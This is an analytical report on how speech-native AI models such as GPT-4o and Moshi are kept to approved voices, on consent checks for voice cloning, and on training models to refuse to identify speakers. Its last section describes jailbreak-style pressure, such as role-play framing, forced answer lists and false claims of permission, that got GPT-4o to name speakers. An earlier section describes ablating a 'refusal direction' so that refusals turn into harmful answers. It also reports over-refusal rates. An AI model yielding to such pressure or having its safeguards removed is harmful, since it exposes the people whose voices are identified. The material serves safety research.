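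A proper comparison would test one model on both naming and matching voices, using the same famous and unfamiliar people and words that don't reveal who is speaking. It would also need real changes of speaker. The software behind SpeakerSleuth's altered turns changes a voice's timbre but keeps the original speaker's rhythm and intonation, so a model that recognises people partly by their pacing could judge that the same person is still speaking.

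## How is a model kept to its approved voices?

In OpenAI's published design for GPT-4o, the model receives a sample of the approved voice and is trained to answer in it, and a classifier ends the conversation if the model uses another voice. OpenAI reports that the classifier caught every meaningful deviation in its tests, but it has published too little about those tests to show how often the classifier would fail in use. The French lab Kyutai relied on training alone for its model Moshi. Moshi kept its voice well in the first minute of conversation, but its voice and those of similar models drift in ten-minute conversations.

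### The sample, the training and the classifier

OpenAI post-trained GPT-4o on conversations paired with ideal completions, the replies the model should give. The system message contains a sample of the preset voice, and OpenAI used that voice for every ideal completion in its audio data. For example, if the sample is a woman's voice and a man from Cork asks how long to boil an egg, the ideal completion would be "About seven minutes" in the woman's voice.

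In the usual form of this training, software adjusts the model's weights to reduce

L = − Σ_t log p(a_t | sample, user's audio, reply so far)

where a_1, a_2 and so on are the audio tokens of the ideal completion. L is low when the model gives those tokens a high probability. The tokens carry the woman's voice as well as her words, so a model that expected the right words in the man's voice would have a high L, and training would push it away from his voice. Users' voices vary from one example to the next, but the reply always matches the sample. With several preset voices in the training data, the model also can't simply memorise one voice and ignore the sample.

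Training a model to use only its approved voices affects every reply, including refusals. If a user asks ChatGPT to talk like his boss, the model should decline, and do so in an approved voice. The training also matters when nobody has asked for an imitation. GPT-4o, for example, once burst out with "No!" and continued in a tester's voice.

OpenAI acknowledged that the model could still use the wrong voice after this training, so it added a classifier that checks the output voice as GPT-4o generates audio. If the voice doesn't match the chosen preset, the system blocks the output and ends the conversation. Another approved preset voice also counts as a mismatch.

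OpenAI has not published how the classifier works. A simple version would compute a speaker embedding for the last second or two of speech, compare it with an embedding of the preset voice, and raise an alarm when the similarity fell below a threshold. A high threshold would catch more imitations, but it might also stop the approved voice when it laughs or whispers. A longer stretch of speech would give a more reliable embedding, but the listener would hear more of the wrong voice before the system reacted.

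### What the classifier's figures show

OpenAI reports the classifier's recall, which is the share of real deviations it catches, and its precision, which is the share of its alarms that are correct.

| Language | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Other languages | 0.95 | 1.0 |

The test set included speech in other preset voices, clips in which the model had used a voice from the prompt, and assorted recordings of people. The clips with a voice from the prompt are closest to the fault OpenAI saw in testing. Telling one actor's preset voice from another's may be much easier, especially if one is a man and the other a woman. OpenAI doesn't give separate results for the three kinds of sample or say how many there were of each.

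OpenAI claims that the system catches "100% of meaningful deviations from the system voice". A footnote defines the system voice as one of the predefined voices but does not define "meaningful", so it is unclear whether a reply that slid halfway from the preset voice toward the user's would count. If OpenAI excluded such borderline cases, the test omitted the ones a classifier is most likely to miss.

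Even perfect recall leaves room for misses in use, and how much room depends on the size of the test. If the classifier misses a fraction p of deviations, the chance that it catches n independent ones in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that still fits the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a test includes 60 deviations and misses none, the true miss rate could still be as high as 5%. With 3,000 deviations and no misses, it could be as high as about 0.1%. OpenAI doesn't say how many deviations its test included. The calculation also assumes that deviations in use resemble those in the test, so even a large test would not rule out misses on a kind of voice it left out.

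Precision is harder to interpret, because it depends on how common deviations are. A smoke alarm that goes off for one piece of toast in twenty would look precise in a test where half the kitchens were on fire, and much less so in an ordinary street. Write π for the share of deviations in the test, P for precision and f for the false-alarm rate, which is the share of conversations in the correct voice that the classifier wrongly stops. With perfect recall,

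f = [π / (1 − π)] × [(1 − P) / P]

If half of the test items were deviations, a precision of 0.96 would mean a false-alarm rate of about 4.2%. Now suppose that one real conversation in 1,000 contains a deviation. Out of 100,000 conversations, the classifier would correctly stop 100 and wrongly stop about 4,160, so only about 2% of its alarms would be right. These numbers are an illustration. OpenAI has published neither the mix in its test nor the rate of deviations in use, and other assumptions give very different results:

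| Assumed share of deviations in the test | Implied false-alarm rate | Correct alarms, if one conversation in 1,000 has a deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.46% | 18% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 2.3% |
| 90% | 37.5% | 0.3% |

The last row is implausible unless OpenAI used a different threshold after release, because nobody could run a service that cut off more than a third of its conversations. Even at the middle row's 4.2%, a person who talked to ChatGPT once a day would lose a conversation about every three and a half weeks. The true rate was probably lower, but we can't establish that from the published precision.

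OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that false alarms may disconnect more conversations than necessary in languages other than English, and calls this a problem of quality and usability. The table barely shows the problem, since precision is only 0.01 lower than in English. But OpenAI notes that the second row pools roughly the 20 most-spoken languages and that performance varies between them. If every language produced the same number of alarms, nineteen languages at 0.96 and one at 0.76 would give the published 0.95, yet nearly one alarm in four would be wrong in the last language. OpenAI found the differences between languages through examples from its outside testers, and has not published results for each language.

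### Moshi's single voice

Kyutai took a simpler approach with Moshi, an openly released speech-native model. One actor recorded monologues in more than 70 speaking styles, which the lab used to make a speech synthesiser speak in the actor's voice (*Moshi*, 2024). The synthesiser then produced more than 20,000 hours of scripted conversations for the last stage of training. In each conversation, Moshi had the actor's voice and the user had a randomly chosen one.

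Some of the scripts had the user ask Moshi to sound angry or talk like a pirate. Because the actor had recorded many styles, Moshi could learn to change how it spoke without changing whose voice it used. Moshi also handles its own speech and the user's as two separate audio streams, which may make it easier to keep the voices apart. It has no output classifier.

Kyutai measured the consistency of Moshi's voice by generating 100 hours of conversation between Moshi and a second synthetic speaker. Speaker verification software compared an embedding of each stretch of Moshi's speech with embeddings of the first stretch from each speaker. Kyutai excluded stretches that began in the first 15 seconds because Moshi's opening turn served as the reference. Moshi's voice was closer to its own reference in 10,249 cases (98.7%) and closer to the other speaker's in 133 (1.3%).

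Those 133 cases are not necessarily imitations, because embeddings of short or noisy speech can be unreliable. The test could also miss real changes, since a switch to a third person's voice would usually still have counted as a success if that voice was closer to Moshi's than to the other speaker's. Kyutai reported no cases of a user trying to make Moshi change its voice in this test, so the 1.3% applies to ordinary conversation.

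Kyutai also checked whether the voice became less consistent as a conversation went on. Of the stretches starting 20 to 25 seconds in, 98.4% were closer to Moshi's own reference, compared with 99.3% of those starting 40 to 45 seconds in. The lab concluded that the voice did not drift, but it reported no figures past 45 seconds.

A model can also produce an unapproved voice that it learned in training. An early version of Kyutai's model, trained on data that contained duplicate recordings, reproduced the most frequently repeated 16-second segment in up to 0.19% of the recordings it generated without a prompt. After the lab removed the duplicates, the segment did not appear in 100,000 attempts, even when researchers supplied its first three seconds. Training on conversations also stopped the repetition, but *Moshi* warns that someone might be able to undo that training.

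### Drift in longer conversations

In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested Moshi and three newer full-duplex models, which can listen while they speak. The researchers ran 90 ten-minute conversations per model with a simulated user who responded to whatever the model said. They used speaker embeddings to score how closely the model's voice in each later minute matched its voice in the first.

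| Model | Second minute | Fifth minute | Eighth minute | Tenth minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 0.775 | 0.762 | 0.764 | 0.734 |
| Moshi | 0.682 | 0.643 | 0.590 | no usable sessions |
| PersonaPlex | 0.733 | 0.636 | 0.327 | 0.284 |
| Raon-SpeechChat | 0.816 | 0.804 | 0.688 | 0.234 |

The scores fell for different reasons. By the tenth minute, a recogniser's transcripts of PersonaPlex and Raon-SpeechChat had error rates near 98% when compared with the models' own text, so their low scores partly reflect garbled sound. Moshi was still speaking clearly in the eighth minute, with an error rate of 1.8%, so its smaller fall is better evidence that the voice itself had changed. However, only 43 of Moshi's 90 sessions contributed to its eighth-minute score, and only 12 of Raon-SpeechChat's sessions contributed to its last score.

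Kim and colleagues did not measure whether the voices moved toward the user's, so their result for Moshi is compatible with Kyutai's. Moshi's voice could drift from where it started and still be closer to its own reference than to the user's voice. Such drift would be a fault in a booking agent that should sound the same throughout a call, but it would not be the privacy problem that OpenAI built its classifier to stop.

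The researchers reduced the drift in the three newer models without adding any new recordings of the approved voice. They had each model generate short stretches of dialogue, where it performed well, and then trained it to behave the same way when those stretches formed one long conversation. This raised PersonaPlex's score in the tenth minute from 0.284 to 0.518. A second change, which kept roughly the last ten seconds of conversation in full and compressed everything earlier, raised the score to 0.630. Much of the drift therefore seems to come from how these models handle a long conversation history.

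Repeatedly returning to the original sample also helps keep the voice from drifting. *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) describes a Turkish text-to-speech system that reads long texts in short chunks. When the team based each chunk partly on the end of the previous one, the cloned voice drifted and its similarity to the original speaker fell by 0.058 to 0.074, so they went back to basing every chunk on the original recording. GPT-4o also uses the same sample throughout a conversation, though OpenAI hasn't reported how much the voice drifts over time.

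A model keeps to a voice less well when it has only a sample of that voice than when it was trained on it. In *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026), the words produced by an open voice model's speech generator stayed clear over four turns, but its similarity to voices absent from its training data fell from 0.757 to 0.685. A companion study, *VoiceChat-TTS* (2026), found that the generator preserved voices better when they were well represented in its training data. This is a reason to train on the preset voices, as OpenAI and Kyutai both did. When a customer adds a voice later, the model may have only a short sample of it.

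Later training can also undo a developer's work. In *Reproducing the Speech Labels of Qwen3-Omni's Talker* (2026), researchers trained a small add-on to give Qwen3-Omni, an open model from Alibaba, more voices. When the original model answered spoken English questions, it kept its preset voice, Aiden, with a similarity score of 0.994. With the add-on, Aiden's score fell to 0.74, and the answers came out in the voice of a Chinese speaker from the new training data. Typed questions did not cause the change, so a developer who tested the new voices only with typed questions would have missed it. In a smaller experiment, another voice that had drifted recovered to 0.988 when half of the training examples included spoken questions in the same language. Each voice answered only 20 questions.

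Drift is also a problem in very long recordings. *MOSS-TTS Technical Report* (2026) names it as the speech synthesiser's main remaining fault at that length, ahead of errors in the words.

*A Novel Automatic Framework for Speaker Drift Detection in Synthesized Speech* (2026) proposes dividing an utterance into three parts and comparing the embeddings of neighbouring parts. This could detect a sudden switch of voice but might miss a gradual drift, because each part may be similar enough to the one before it. OpenAI's classifier compares the output with the chosen preset voice, so it should detect small changes once they add up to a large enough difference.

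Alania-2 uses a cruder check for its two built-in voices, neither of which belongs to a real person. After the first chunk of a text, the system measures the median pitch of each new chunk and rejects it if the pitch falls outside the voice's range, which is 199.6 to 238.6 Hz for the female voice. Another woman's voice with a similar pitch would pass. The system regenerates a rejected chunk up to twice and keeps the best attempt. If the listener would otherwise have to wait, it plays the chunk unchecked. A false alarm therefore uses a little extra computing time in Alania-2, whereas in ChatGPT it ends the conversation. A live assistant has less time to try again, because it can't prepare its next answer before the user has spoken.

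### Adding a voice with the speaker's consent

OpenAI also lets some business customers add their own voices. According to its developer guide, only eligible customers can create voices from recordings, and they have to contact its sales team. Each organisation can have up to 20 such voices. The customer uploads two recordings. In the first, the speaker reads a fixed sentence agreeing that OpenAI may create a synthetic version of their voice. OpenAI provides the sentence in 16 languages and rejects recordings that depart from the script. The second recording is a sample of up to 60 seconds for the model to copy.

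OpenAI uses speaker verification to reject an upload if the consent recording and the voice sample come from different people. If a hotel chain hired an actor for its booking line, she would read the consent sentence and record a sample, and the chain couldn't replace her sample with a famous singer's. OpenAI has not published how often the check accepts the wrong person or rejects the right one.

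The check can show that the voice in the sample also read the sentence, but that doesn't prove the person agreed. Because the sentence is public and never changes, a fraudster might try to produce it with a different cloning program. OpenAI's guide does not mention a test for synthetic speech or a live reading. The sentence also doesn't name the speaker or the customer. Microsoft asks speakers to state their own name and the name of the company that will use the voice, so a recording for one company is harder to reuse at another.

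The second route, Prompt-to-Voice, is open to all of OpenAI's API customers and requires no consent recording, because the customer only describes a voice in words. OpenAI tells customers not to ask for the voice of a named person, public figure or fictional character, and does not allow children's voices. A description gives the model less to copy than a recording does, but the model could still produce a voice close to a real person's, by chance or because the customer described that person in detail. There is also no consenting speaker to compare the voice with.

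On either route, the customer chooses the voice before the session starts and has to start a new session to change it, so a caller cannot switch the hotel's agent to another saved voice by asking it to sound like someone else. The guide does not state whether an output classifier checks the agent's speech against the custom voice during the call.

### Two levels of checking in Alania-2

Alania-2 offers two kinds of cloned voice, and its developer, PatientDesk AI, checks consent much more strictly for one than for the other. To make a professional clone, the company trains a small add-on to the model on one to five minutes of speech. An instant clone needs only 3 to 30 seconds of recorded speech and no extra training. In a test with four speakers, professional clones scored about 0.77 for similarity to the real voice and instant clones about 0.66.

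For a professional clone, the voice's owner has to read a random Turkish sentence aloud in a web browser. The sentence is one of about three million combinations and expires after 15 minutes. Speech recognition checks the words, and a speaker embedding checks that the voice matches the uploaded recordings. An old recording of the speaker would almost certainly contain the wrong sentence. PatientDesk's own service also refuses to generate any sentence currently in use as a test, so nobody can pass by using an instant clone from the same company. A clone from another company could still pass, and Saygili and colleagues report no test against one.

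The researchers tested the voice comparison on recordings from 13 consenting participants. They report that, at their chosen threshold, it rejects 0.5% of genuine readings and accepts 0.45% of readings by someone else. The 0.45% corresponds to about 11 of the 2,460 different-speaker pairs. The 0.5% can't be a simple count, because there were only 84 same-speaker pairs and a single rejection would have been 1.2%. If the system rejected none of the 84, the true rate could still be as high as about 3.6% by the 3/n rule, and possibly higher because the pairs come from so few people. The impostors were other participants, not mimics or relatives chosen because they sounded alike.

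For an instant clone, PatientDesk requires only a statement that the user has the speaker's consent, and it stores that statement with the voice. A man who wanted to copy his former wife's voice could upload her voicemail greeting and tick the box. Saygili and colleagues acknowledge that nothing else prevents misuse. The company puts its "AI-generated" label in the audio file's metadata, so a person who heard the clone over the telephone wouldn't see it. The researchers plan to add a watermark and to require live verification for instant clones as well.

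## How is a model trained to refuse to say who is speaking?

OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to name a speaker from the voice alone, but to give a name when the words identify the speaker. In OpenAI's tests, the released model was wrong on about 2 in 100 requests it should have refused and about 17 in 100 it should have answered. OpenAI has not published the data or method behind those figures. The closest published training method is for a related task, withholding what a bystander said, and it roughly doubled the refusal rates of two open models.

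### The transcript test

In OpenAI's two examples, a transcript would be enough to name Abraham Lincoln from "four score and seven years ago", but not to name a celebrity saying a random sentence. In the longer version of the system card, OpenAI adds that GPT-4o may answer if the audio "contains content that explicitly identifies the speaker". A transcript would also be enough in that case, for example when a caller gives her name.

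All three cases fit a single test, though OpenAI does not put it this way. The model may name a speaker only if a transcript alone would make that name highly probable. Otherwise it should refuse, even if the voice would identify the speaker.

A cascaded system passes this test automatically, because its text model receives w but not v. Training therefore aims to make a speech-native model answer this one question as a cascaded system would.

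| Recording | Name a transcript would give | Name the voice might give | Reply under the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity says "I left my umbrella on the bus" | None | The celebrity | Refuse |
| A stranger recites "four score and seven years ago" | Lincoln | None | Name Lincoln |
| The celebrity recites the same line | Lincoln | The celebrity | Name Lincoln only |
| A caller says "Hi, this is Anna from the clinic" | Anna | None | Name Anna |

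The third row is an inference, since OpenAI doesn't discuss a famous person reciting someone else's famous words.

When someone recites a line by Lincoln, a careful reply to the question of who is speaking would attribute the words to Lincoln and leave the speaker unnamed. Similarly, if a caller says "this is Anna from the clinic", a model can report that "the caller says she is Anna". That report is accurate even if the caller is a fraudster.

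The test gives less guidance when a speaker's words narrow down who he might be but identifying him also requires his voice. Suppose a man in a recording says "when I was chancellor". A transcript leaves a few dozen candidates, and hearing his voice may be enough to pick him out. On a strict reading of the test, the model should say only that the speaker claims to be a former chancellor. OpenAI's examples don't settle whether that reading is correct.

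### Different rules for traits

The model may use a speaker's voice as evidence of their traits, though not of their name, if the sound could plausibly support the answer. GPT-4o should refuse to make guesses that OpenAI calls "ungrounded inference". These include guesses about a speaker's race, intelligence, occupation, personality, appearance, religious or political views, gender identity, sexual preference and criminal history. GPT-4o should hedge its answers to questions about accent or nationality, which fall under "sensitive trait attribution", for instance by saying that the speaker sounds as if they have a British accent.

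If a user plays a colleague's voicemail and asks whether she sounds clever, GPT-4o should decline, to protect her from a baseless judgement. If he asks where her accent is from, it should offer a guess. If he asks for her name, it should decline even if it recognises her voice, to protect her from being correctly identified.

A model needs to hedge a guess about a speaker's nationality more strongly than a guess about their accent, because the two can differ. A woman who grew up in Lagos and has held a Canadian passport for thirty years may still have a Nigerian accent.

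The share of correct responses to questions about a speaker's traits rose from 60% in an early version of GPT-4o to 84% in the released version. OpenAI combined questions the model should refuse and questions it should answer in one score, so the remaining errors could be refusals to discuss an accent or, much more seriously, guesses about someone's religion.

### Errors per 100 requests

OpenAI reports that the early version of GPT-4o correctly handled 83% of the speaker identification requests it should refuse, and the released version 98%. For requests it should answer, the figure rose from 70% to 83%.

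| Kind of request | Errors per 100, early version | Errors per 100, released version |
|---|---|---|
| Should refuse | 17 | 2 |
| Should answer | 30 | 17 |

OpenAI gives the gains as 14 and 12 points in the accompanying text, although the scores differ by 15 and 13. Rounding could explain both discrepancies. For example, a rise from 0.834 to 0.976 is a gain of 14.2 points, but the rounded scores, 0.83 and 0.98, differ by 15.

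Both scores improved, so GPT-4o got better at telling the two kinds of request apart. Training that only made it more reluctant to name anyone would have raised the first score but lowered the second. The remaining errors are mostly wrong refusals. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-4o may sometimes refuse to identify the speaker of a famous quotation when it should answer.

The 2% error rate is hard to interpret without knowing whose voices were in the test. GPT-4o can't name a plumber it has never encountered, so a clip of him is easy to get right. Suppose that a share k of the clips had voices the model could recognise, and that it never offered a name for the others. Its error rate on recognisable voices would then be

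0.02 / k

The model would have named 2% of the voices it knew if every clip had a recognisable voice, and 20% if one in ten did. Likewise, if one in five did, the early version's 17% would mean that it named 85% of the voices it knew. These shares of recognisable voices are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real one.

OpenAI also doesn't report the size of the test, its prompts or how it graded replies, such as whether a confident but wrong name counted as a failure. If the test had 100 clips and two errors, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 7%. With 1,000 clips and 20 errors, the range would be 1.3% to 3.1%. In *SEA-SpeechBench* (2026), an independent benchmark, GPT-4o refused 89.5% of the speaker-recognition questions and answered the rest correctly, which suggests that it could still recognize speakers after the training.

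Little is public about this training. OpenAI had more than 100 outside testers examine risks that included person identification. OpenAI sometimes used their findings to generate targeted synthetic data, but does not say whether any of that data concerned voices and names.

### The usual training methods

To train a model to refuse to identify speakers, a developer would probably start with supervised fine-tuning, the same kind of training on ideal replies that keeps GPT-4o to its approved voices. OpenAI has not said that it used this method for speaker identification. Each token of the ideal reply adds the negative logarithm of its probability to the loss.

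Suppose a user plays a clip of a well-known newsreader saying "I left my umbrella on the bus" and asks "Who is this?" The target reply is "I can't identify people from their voices, but I can tell you what was said." Before training, the model might give her name a probability of 0.7 as the first word of its reply, and "I" a probability of 0.2. The first word of the target reply adds −log 0.2, or 1.61, to the loss. Training raises the probability of "I", and once it reaches 0.95, that word adds only 0.05 to the loss. Since the probabilities of all possible first words must sum to 1, the newsreader's name can then have a probability of at most 0.05.

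To prevent over-refusal, the developer also needs an example in which a stranger recites the Gettysburg Address, the user asks the same question, and the target reply attributes the words to Lincoln.

Even with those two examples, the model may learn to refuse whenever a voice is famous if all the famous voices say random sentences and all the strangers recite quotations. The developer can prevent this by recording each person saying both kinds of sentence, so that only the words predict the right reply.

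The training data should also include refusals for unknown voices, so that the model gives the same reply whether or not it recognises the speaker. If it says "I can't identify people from their voices" about a newsreader but "I don't know who that is" about a plumber, the difference reveals that it recognises the newsreader.

In preference training, the other standard method, the preferred reply y⁺ to the newsreader's clip is the refusal and the rejected reply y⁻ is her name. For the Lincoln clip, y⁺ attributes the words to Lincoln and y⁻ is a needless refusal. One widely used version, direct preference optimisation, reduces

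L = − log σ( β [ log (p_θ(y⁺ | x) / p_ref(y⁺ | x)) − log (p_θ(y⁻ | x) / p_ref(y⁻ | x)) ] )

Here x is the recording together with the question, p_θ is the probability under the model in training, and p_ref is the probability under a frozen copy of the model made before this training. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts any number z to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly changes from the frozen copy affect the loss. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the refusal ten times as probable as before and the newsreader's name a tenth as probable, the bracket becomes 4.6. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.49.

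The rejected replies can come from the model's own mistakes. Whenever a tester gets an early version to name a speaker, the developer can use that reply as a new y⁻ and only needs to write a better answer. OpenAI says it aligned GPT-4o to human preferences in post-training, but it doesn't say whether it did so to teach the model to refuse to identify speakers.

Reinforcement learning goes a step further and scores replies the model generates during training. Ghosh, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Flamingo Next*, used it for an open audio model from NVIDIA. Their method, GRPO, generates a group of replies to one request, scores each, and compares each score with the group's average:

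A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes replies with a positive A_i more probable and replies with a negative A_i less probable. If six of eight replies to the newsreader's clip refused to name her and scored 1, and the other two named her and scored 0, each refusal would get an A_i of +0.58. Each reply that named her would get −1.73, so the rarer mistakes would have a larger effect per reply than the refusals.

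Ghosh and colleagues used 386,000 safety examples covering 536 hours of audio. They say the examples teach the model to refuse requests to extract personally identifiable information, which could include a name. The samples they print cover other things, such as stealing from a cash register or lying on a CV. The safety score they report, 98.84 against 98.26 for the previous model, is for AdvBench, a collection of ordinary harmful requests, so it doesn't measure whether the model would name a speaker. They also trained the model on a task they call "speaker identification", but in that task the model only labels an utterance as coming from the first speaker in a recording, the second, and so on.

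### Bystander Privacy Fine-Tuning

The closest training method with full details and before-and-after results is in *Protecting Bystander Privacy via Selective Hearing in Audio LLMs* (Zhan, Sun and colleagues, 2025). It is meant to teach a model to answer questions about its user's speech and refuse questions about anyone talking in the background. If a woman dictates a shopping list in a waiting room while a man behind her discusses his test results on the phone, the model should be able to repeat her list but not his results. The method protects what bystanders say, but it does not teach a model to withhold their names when it recognises their voices.

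The researchers built their training data from a public collection of recorded meetings. They took two- to three-minute stretches in which one person did most of the talking, then mixed in 20 to 50 seconds of another person's speech at a lower volume, with some echo. This gave them 3,768 recordings and about 75,000 questions, half about each speaker.

Each question appeared with two different instructions. One told the model to answer normally, and the other told it to refuse if the question was about the bystander. The correct reply to the same question about the same recording could therefore depend on the instruction. A model that always refused or always answered questions about quiet voices would fail half of its bystander examples.

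Zhan and colleagues trained two open models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni 7B and Step-Audio-2-mini. They changed only the language model inside each and froze the parts that process sound. They also used low-rank adaptation, which leaves a large weight matrix W as it is and trains a small correction:

W′ = W + BA

With a rank of 32, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, the correction has 256,000 trainable numbers instead of 16 million.

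The test used 200 new recordings. Half were mixtures like those in training. For the other half, pairs of volunteers, one playing the user and the other the bystander, read scripts aloud in scenes such as a café, a gym and a bus.

| Result when told to ignore the bystander, unless noted | Qwen before | Qwen after | Step-Audio before | Step-Audio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses open-ended questions about the bystander | 45% | 92% | 48% | 96% |
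| Refuses open-ended questions about the main speaker | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Picks the bystander's true answer when it has to choose one of four | 61.5% | 55.4% | 68.2% | 28.0% |
| Answers bystander questions correctly when allowed to | 48.2% | 82.0% | 54.7% | 81.0% |

The first two rows show a clear success, since refusals about the bystander doubled while accuracy on questions about the main speaker barely fell. The second row matters because a model can refuse often and still do poorly on questions it should answer. Llama-Omni 2, another model in the study, chose "I don't know" for 87% of multiple-choice questions about the bystander but got only 32.9% of the questions about the main speaker right.

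For the third row, the researchers removed "I don't know" from the multiple-choice answers, so the model had to pick one of four. After the same training, Step-Audio-2-mini chose the true answer 28.0% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while Qwen still chose it 55.4% of the time, only six points less than before. Qwen had nonetheless learned to refuse 92% of the open-ended questions. A refusal rate measured with ordinary questions would not have revealed this difference between the models.

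The last row shows that both models got much better at understanding the bystander when they were allowed to answer. The training taught them to pick out a quiet second voice and to withhold its words on instruction, so it strengthened the ability it was meant to restrain. GPT-4o should refuse to name a speaker whatever its user says, but these models learned to answer when told to answer normally, so the bystander has little protection if the user controls the instruction.

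The trained models were also less reliable on the volunteers' recordings than on artificial mixtures. When "I don't know" was an option, Qwen correctly chose it for 99.6% of bystander questions about the mixtures and 90.0% of those about the volunteers' recordings. Step-Audio-2-mini scored 99.4% and 92.8%. Part of the skill may depend on how the researchers mixed the training audio. The researchers also warn that the models may fail when a recording has more than one main speaker.

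A developer could adapt the recipe to names by replacing the two instructions with two kinds of sentence, random ones and famous quotations, spoken by the same people. The developer would need recordings of people the model can recognise, because otherwise a refusal wouldn't show that the model withholds names it could give. Nobody has published such a dataset with results from before and after training.

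In *VoxPrivacy*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model for another kind of refusal, which depends on who is asking. If a father tells a shared home assistant about a surprise party, the assistant should discuss it with him later but not with his daughter. The researchers fine-tuned the open model Kimi-Audio on more than 4,000 hours of synthetic dialogue, using 1,800 speakers. They mixed in over 1,500 hours of general tasks, such as transcription and ordinary conversation, so that the model would not lose its other skills.

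### Which layers a refusal depends on

Most speech-native models start from a text model that has already learned to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI found that GPT-4o's text refusals carried over well to speech. When it converted its text safety tests to audio, the share of replies that were not unsafe was 1.0, compared with 0.99 for text.

Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, investigated where in the network such refusals take effect. They had synthetic voices read out 588 harmful requests and 588 harmless ones on similar subjects. For each request, they compared the probability that the model's reply would begin with a refusal, such as "I'm sorry", with the probability that it would begin with compliance, such as "Sure":

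G = log Σ e^z (refusal openings) − log Σ e^z (compliance openings)

Here z is the model's raw score for each possible first token. The higher G is, the more the model leans towards refusing.

A language model passes a long vector of numbers through its layers, and each layer modifies it. At a given layer, Foo and Lee averaged the vectors for harmful requests and for harmless ones, and took the direction r from one average to the other. They then removed that direction from the vector x,

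x′ = x − (x · r) r

and rescaled the result to its old length before letting the model continue. If G falls sharply, the refusal depended on what was in that direction at that layer. They tested the effect on categories of harm they had not used to find r.

In Qwen2.5-Omni, removing the direction at layer 16 of 28 lowered G by 7.10, from an average of 6.85 to slightly below zero. Removing the corresponding direction at the projector, which passes sound from the audio encoder to the language model, lowered G by 0.013. Within the language model, the effect was strongest between layers 15 and 18 and still about half its maximum at layer 26. In four other audio models, the effect was also largest in the middle-to-late layers of the language model.

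When Foo and Lee used typed requests to find the direction, then removed it while the model processed speech, they got 99% of the effect. The refusal therefore seems to depend largely on a feature the model learned in text training.

That shows which layers the model's first word depends on, but not where the model decides to refuse. The exact size of the effect also depends on the choice of harmless requests. With more naturally worded ones, the drop at layer 16 was 1.79. Changing the first word also doesn't always change the answer. G fell by a similar amount in Qwen and another model, DeSTA2.5, but the intervention turned 75% of Qwen's refusals into harmful answers and none of DeSTA2.5's.

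The wording of Foo and Lee's harmful requests was itself harmful, so a transcript contained everything the model needed to refuse. Under the transcript test, the same is true of speaker identification. "Who is this?" plus a sentence about an umbrella calls for a refusal whoever is speaking, so the model could in principle decide from the words and refuse using the mechanism it inherited. The voice matters because it makes a name available, which the refusal has to outweigh. GPT-4o made most of its errors on quotations, as would a model that refused by default unless the words clearly supplied a name. This pattern fits the explanation, but it also fits many others.

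Bystander privacy is different, because only the sound shows which of two people said something. Zhan and colleagues trained only the language model and still got refusals that depended on the sound, so the inherited text model can learn such refusals. Their study doesn't show which layers produce them.

Information about who is speaking may be hard to find in the layers that Foo and Lee identified. In *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026) examined Gemma-4-12B, an open Google model that feeds sound almost directly into its 48-layer language model. At each layer, they trained a simple classifier to pick the speaker from a fixed set of people. It was right 99.7% of the time at layer 6, 1.6% at layer 24 and 0.4% at layer 48, compared with 0.2% for guessing. Classifiers for the speaker's gender remained almost perfect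 through the last layer.

If other models behave similarly, a model that refuses based on a particular person's voice would have to extract that information early and carry it forward in another form, perhaps as a name, while one that refuses based on gender could use information in the later layers. But Rahul and colleagues used a base model with no refusal training, gave it no question to answer, and tested voices that it had no particular reason to have learned to link to names. Their classifiers could also have missed information stored in a more complicated form. In *AudioLens* (2025), a study of three older audio models, information about a sound's attributes generally increased with depth, so the fading in Gemma may not be typical.

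Foo and Lee say the main next steps are to study human speech and mechanisms that do not rely on a transcript. The bystander models would suit this work. Researchers could give a model the same sentence in the main speaker's voice and in the bystander's, then look for the layer at which removing the difference between the two voices stops the refusal.

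## Do the refusals to identify speakers hold when users push?

GPT-4o usually refuses a plain request to name a speaker, but it often complies when its instructions make naming seem acceptable. OpenAI reports that the released model responded correctly to 98% of the requests it should refuse. In a Princeton experiment with more persuasive instructions, it refused no more than 16.1% of the clips for any speaker and named the right person in nearly half of all clips. When researchers asked models to guess a speaker's traits, GPT-4o refused more often than most other models, several of which almost never refused.

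### Kinds of pressure

The methods researchers have tested for getting past refusals require little technical skill. A user can assign the model a role, such as an expert whose job includes giving the answer, or present the request as a technical task, such as sorting recordings. A user can also offer a fixed list of answers that doesn't include a refusal, or claim that the circumstances allow an answer.

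People give way to similar pressure. A hotel receptionist who won't tell a stranger who is staying there might confirm a name for a caller who says he is a guest's doctor, or who reads out a list of guests and asks her to correct it. She could check the doctor's claim by ringing his surgery. A model usually can't check, so it has to accept such claims from everyone or from no one.

Rewording a request can get past a refusal because refusal training doesn't necessarily remove the model's link between a voice and a name. When the user asks for an answer from a fixed list, refusing also conflicts with the model's training to follow instructions about the form of its answer. This explanation fits the results below, though none of the studies tested it directly.

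### Naming 12 public figures

He and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o would name 12 public figures from their voices, as part of an argument that developers should give a model no more of a recording than its task requires. The public figures ranged from Donald Trump and Billie Eilish to the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the poet Ocean Vuong. For each person, the team took one to two hours of audio from YouTube videos published after June 2024. GPT-4o's training data ended before then, so it could not have memorised the recordings. The researchers cut 150 random clips from each person's audio, 50 each at lengths of five, ten and fifteen seconds.

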